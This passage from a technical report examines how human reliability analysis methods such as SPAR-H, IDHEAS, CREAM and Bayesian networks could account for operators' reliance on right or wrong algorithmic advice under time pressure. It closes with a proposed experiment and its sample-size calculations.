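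Automating the rating does not remove this choice. *The HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Tool* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) describes software that recalculates some SPAR-H factors as a simulated accident unfolds. The software compares the remaining time, taken from a plant model, with the duration of the task. Its rules give the same three time ratings as above, depending on whether the duration is 40 seconds or 5. The rules have no level for barely adequate time, so they would count the original alarm, with two minutes for a three-minute check, as a failure.

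Park and colleagues set aside interactions between factors within a single task, arguing that these mainly result from overlapping definitions. That is a fair description of time and stress in SPAR-H, but not of time and advice, because an algorithm's accuracy is plainly different from the time available.

A more consistent approach would treat the time needed as a mixture, in which a share *r* of cases needs 5 seconds and the rest need 40. If every unfinished check counts as a failure, the error rate with 30 seconds available is *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*). When *r* is 0.8, the error rate is 0.21 for the good algorithm and 0.36 for the poor one.

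CREAM's developer told Baweja and colleagues that available time is psychological, meaning the time people think they have. This seems right for *r*, since operators decide whether to begin a check before they know how long it will take. But whether they finish it depends on the time they actually have.

### Using the factors that methods already have

There are at least five ways to bring the advice into the calculation. They differ in how much of each is published and how much is an extrapolation to algorithmic advice:

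| Remedy | Published | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Information factor in IDHEAS | The factor and the formula | Treating a recommendation as information |
| Linked conditions in CREAM | The rules that link them | Using them to rate how accurate advice is |
| Separate branches | A developer's general suggestion to change the risk model | Splitting by right and wrong advice |
| Time and stress acting on *r* and *e* | Experiments on reliance | The calculation for human reliability analysis |
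| Bayesian network | A network version of SPAR-H | Adding advice and reliance to it |

IDHEAS would need the least change. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022), one of the three base factors is the availability and reliability of information. A recommendation is a kind of information, so an analyst could assign a higher base probability when the algorithm is less accurate.

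If the base probability of error is 0.04 with right advice and 0.24 with wrong advice, a time pressure weight of 2 raises the estimates to 0.08 and 0.48. Pressure then adds six times as much risk when the advice is wrong, which is an improvement on a model that ignores advice quality. But it still adds risk when the advice is right, because the weight for time does not depend on the base factor. IDHEAS also estimates the chance of running out of time separately, so the analyst would again have to decide whether the task takes 40 seconds or 5.

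CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, goes further by linking some of its factors. Hollnagel introduced it in 1998 with nine "common performance conditions", including available time and the number of simultaneous goals. Another condition covers the interface and operational support, including specially designed decision aids, according to the guide *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*. The analyst rates each condition as improving performance, reducing it or having no significant effect. In the basic version, the analyst then counts the improving and reducing conditions to determine how much control the operator has. Each level of control has a range of failure probabilities.

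The links apply only to conditions with a neutral rating. If enough related conditions point the same way, the analyst changes the neutral rating to match them. *Modifying a method for human reliability assessment based on CREAM-BN* (Shirali, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of neutral crew collaboration, which becomes negative if the organisation is deficient and training is inadequate. The paper also links available time to working conditions, the interface and its support, procedures, the number of goals and the time of day.

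For the alarm, a "temporarily inadequate" time is rated neutral. A poor algorithm, too many simultaneous goals and a night shift could help turn that rating negative, while a good algorithm and otherwise favourable conditions could help turn it positive. Advice quality can therefore change how a shortage of time affects the estimate. However, adequate time is already rated positive, so a good algorithm can at most make an operator who is temporarily short of time as reliable as one who has enough. A "continuously inadequate" time stays negative whatever the advice.

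Bedford and Bayley (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability*, examined all 31,104 combinations of ratings and concluded that worse conditions tend to raise the failure probability in both versions of the method. The probability ranges in the basic version are also too wide to distinguish the algorithms in the alarm example. "Opportunistic" control, in which people act on superficial features of the situation, covers probabilities from 0.01 to 0.5, which includes the hurried operator's error rate with both the good algorithm (0.028) and the poor one (0.18).

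### Separate branches for right and wrong advice

An analyst who splits the risk model into branches for right and wrong advice can use a different time multiplier in each, then weight the results by *a*. For the hurried alarm operator, the error rate is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 with right advice and 0.24 × 3.4 = 0.82 with wrong advice.

The main advantage is that *a* can depend on what started the accident. An algorithm might be wrong about 1% of all alarms but 90% of those that occur when a particular sensor has failed. If an accident begins with that sensor failing, the operator's error probability would be 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.74, compared with 0.028 for alarms in general.

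The cause-based decision tree method, which Baweja and colleagues also reviewed, already gives misleading information its own path to failure. It adds up the probabilities of eight ways to fail, including information that misleads the operator. But its developers designed it for situations where time is not a limiting factor, and used a separate, time-based method for the others. Neither method alone would show how having little time changes the effect of misleading advice.

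The multipliers in the branches are also hard to update. The values 0.5 and 3.4 combine the effects of unchecked acceptance and hasty checks. If the plant moved the sensor trend next to the alarm and halved the time a check takes, both multipliers would change, but the analyst could not tell from the branches by how much.

### Time and stress acting on reliance and checking

The analyst can avoid this by accounting for time and stress in *r* and *e* before calculating the final error probability. SPAR-H or HEART could be used to estimate *e*, because checking the readings is an ordinary diagnosis. The estimate of *a* would come from the algorithm's record in similar conditions, and the estimate of *r* from experiments or simulator exercises. If a new display made checking easier, the analyst would revise *r* and *e* and recalculate.

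Zwirglmaier and colleagues (2017) criticise existing methods for lacking causal structure and quantitative traceability. If the time and stress factors depended on advice quality, a reviewer could trace a high estimate to an inaccurate algorithm, to operators often accepting its advice unchecked, or to operators checking it poorly. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

Different kinds of pressure would enter at different points. A deadline could affect both *r* and *e*, as could a task that needs continuous attention. Fear would affect mainly *e*, since McGuire and Bernkopf found no overall effect of emotional stress on reliance. Suppose that the hurried alarm operator also fears dismissal, and that this doubles *e* from 0.10 to 0.20 but leaves *r* at 0.8:

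| Share of advice that is wrong | Error rate without fear | Error rate with fear | Implied stress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.028 | 0.048 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.1 |

A high stress rating in SPAR-H would double both error rates. In this calculation, stress has a smaller effect because the operator judges only a fifth of the cases, and its relative effect is smallest when the algorithm already causes most of the errors. The stress factor therefore depends on the quality of the advice even if stress has no effect on reliance.

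This approach could also represent habits that outlast the pressure. HUNTER already does something similar for stress, whose effect declines over 180 minutes after a stressful task ends. The software multiplies what remains by the stress of later tasks. An analyst could let *r* decline in the same way, but would need new evidence on how fast it should do so. Park and colleagues based the 180-minute figure on a study of a stress hormone, whereas the students in Rice and Keller's experiment kept complying because they had learned to do so.

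### A Bayesian network version of SPAR-H

A Bayesian network can represent all these relationships in one model. Each node is a variable, and an arrow between two nodes shows that one variable directly affects the other. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of the states of its direct causes. Groth and Swiler (2013), in *Use of Limited Data to Construct Bayesian Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, built such a network from SPAR-H, with eight nodes for the performance shaping factors and one for error.

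When the analyst knows the level of every factor, the network gives the same answer as SPAR-H. It differs when something is unknown. SPAR-H then treats the factor as nominal, whereas the network uses the probability of each level. For an action with unknown ergonomics, it combines SPAR-H's multipliers with experts' estimates of how common each level is:

$$0.159 \times 0.5 + 0.683 \times 1 + 0.136 \times 10 + 0.023 \times 50 \approx 3.3$$

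This raises the error probability from 0.001 to 0.0033. An analyst could treat advice the same way, assigning a probability of *a* to wrong advice when nobody knows whether a particular recommendation will be right.

Groth and Swiler also added an arrow from time to stress, because short time can be stressful. The arrow changes how likely each level of stress is, but not the table of error probabilities. The SPAR-H formula fills in just over half of the table's 19,440 combinations of levels. In the rest, failure is certain because the time is inadequate or the operator is unfit. Short time therefore raises the error probability, or leaves it at 1, in every combination. A Bayesian network can represent the reverse effect, where short time lowers the error probability, but the modeller has to specify it.

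For the alarm, an analyst would add one node for whether the advice is right and another for whether the operator accepts it unchecked. Arrows would run from time and competing tasks to unchecked acceptance, and from the two new nodes to error. In the error node's table, unchecked acceptance would give an error probability of 0 if the advice is right and 1 if it is wrong, while checking would give *e*. Time and stress would affect the probability of error only through *r* and *e*.

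The network would give the same error rates as the formula, but it can also work backwards from an error to its likely causes. Suppose an investigator knows only that the alarm operator made a mistake. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the advice was wrong:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Probability after an error without pressure | Probability after an error under pressure |
|---|---|---|
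| 1% | 6% | 29% |
| 20% | 60% | 91% |

Even under pressure, most mistakes with the good algorithm come from overruling correct advice or from faulty checks. When the algorithm is poor and the operator is hurried, the investigator should look at the algorithm first.

### Data and judgment

Adding *r* and *a* gives the analyst more to estimate, and experts may be bad at estimating them. Groth and Swiler acknowledge that it is hard to get accurate conditional probabilities for rare events from experts. With no information about any factor, their own network gives an error probability of 0.078 for an action, 78 times SPAR-H's base value. They suggest that the experts' estimates may have been too pessimistic.

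They nevertheless argue that a lack of data is a reason to build detailed causal models, because such models can combine partial evidence from different sources. This is persuasive only if the sources are compatible. They had access to six sets of data on human performance in nuclear plants, but had difficulty combining them because each recorded different variables.

For advice, the shortage of data matters less than it might seem. The overall error rate is a weighted average of *a* and *e*, so it must lie between them whatever *r* is. For a hurried operator with an *e* of 0.10, it lies between 1% and 10% with the good algorithm and between 10% and 20% with the poor one. An analyst who knows nothing about reliance can already say more than SPAR-H, which gives 20% for both. (The bounds rely on the formula's assumption that *r* and *e* are the same for right and wrong advice.)

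A rough value of *r* then narrows the range considerably. If *r* is 0.8, give or take 0.1, the overall error rate changes by only about one percentage point either way with both algorithms. In the branch with wrong advice, the error rate is 0.82 but could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.91. The cautious choice there is to set *r* to 1, which assumes that the operator accepts every wrong recommendation.

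Some of the other inputs already exist. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission derives IDHEAS-ECA's base probabilities and weights from a database of human error, and these values could help estimate *e*. Groth, Smith and Swiler, in *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, developed a way to update the estimates of existing methods with simulator results. Groth, Smith and Moradi (2018), in *Exploration of methods for using SACADA data to estimate HEPs*, explored a similar use of the Commission's simulator database. To estimate *r* from simulator data, researchers would also need records of whether the advice was right and whether the operator checked it.

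Models of human performance might fill some of the gaps. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) considers them alongside AI and human reliability analysis, and cites work that represents a person with several tasks as a queueing network. Such a simulation could estimate how often an operator would reach a check before time ran out, but not how often an operator with enough time would skip it.

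Values of *r* may also transfer poorly from one workplace to another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. A value from students sorting puzzles would be a weak basis for analysing a control room, where an operator may have to justify each decision.

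Fixed multipliers also require judgment, because analysts make assumptions about reliance when they decide which task to time and whether wrong advice counts as a misleading instrument. Putting *r* on the worksheet at least lets a reviewer challenge the assumption. This might make estimates more consistent, or it might only add another source of disagreement. Researchers could test this by giving the same scenarios to two groups of analysts, one using a worksheet with *r* and the other using fixed multipliers, and comparing the spread of their estimates.

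### An experiment to test the approach

Baweja and colleagues recommend experiments on three factors at a time to learn how factors interact. Time, workload and the correctness of advice would make a suitable set. Participants could handle simulated alarms, each with a recommendation to dismiss or escalate it, and would have to open the sensor readings to check. The experiment would vary:

- **time**, at 150% or 75% of each participant's own average checking time
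- **workload**, with the alarms alone or alongside a valve that needs constant adjustment
- **advice**, which would be right, wrong or absent, in random order

Each participant would work under only one combination of time pressure and workload, because habits formed when hurried can carry over to other conditions. The experimenters would assign the wrong recommendations to randomly chosen alarms, as with seeded errors in a hospital.

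The alarms without advice would provide an estimate of *e*. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes another way to measure people's own ability, which is to record their judgment before and after the advice appears. Comparing the two judgments when the advice is wrong shows how much the advice harms each person, but asking for a first answer could change what the experiment is meant to measure. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, time pressure significantly increased overreliance only when the advice came first.

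Liu also recommends reporting how much people gain from correct advice, since someone who rejects all advice will look resilient when the algorithm is wrong. In one of the datasets Liu reanalysed, on judgments about art, people who held up better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

The software would record whether participants opened the readings before deciding, which would measure *r* directly. The gap between the error rates with right and wrong advice would give a second estimate of *r*. If the two estimates differed, the formula's assumptions would probably be wrong. For example, people might open the readings but hardly look at them.

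The competing accounts predict different results. Starting from error rates of 0.04 with right advice and 0.24 with wrong advice, pressure would change them as follows:

| Account | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Hastier checks only (*e* rises to 0.10) | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| More unchecked acceptance only (*r* rises to 0.8) | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.82 |

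Measuring the error rate with wrong advice is the expensive part. To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

decisions. The number is highest when *p* is 0.5. For a margin of 10 percentage points, it is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 decisions with wrong advice in each condition. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, participants must make about 1,920 decisions with advice to produce them. Four combinations of time and workload would require 7,680.

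These figures hold only if every decision is independent, but decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If each participant received ten wrong recommendations, and one person's responses to them had a correlation of 0.2, the number of decisions needed would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. Each condition would then need about 270 decisions with wrong advice, which would take 27 people making 200 decisions each. The experiment would need 108 people and about 21,600 decisions, not counting alarms without advice.

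Researchers would need about 120 independent decisions with wrong advice per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.24 to 0.41, so the larger experiment is about the right size. A shift in *r* from 0.2 to 0.8 would be obvious with far fewer decisions, but it is less plausible.

Making 20% of the recommendations wrong would reduce the number of decisions needed from 1,920 to 480. But participants would probably notice and trust the algorithm less, so the experiment would measure reliance on a poor algorithm. Licensed operators are too few and too busy for an experiment of this size. Researchers could run it with trained students first, then use a shorter simulator exercise to see whether operators' *r* changes in the same direction as the students'.
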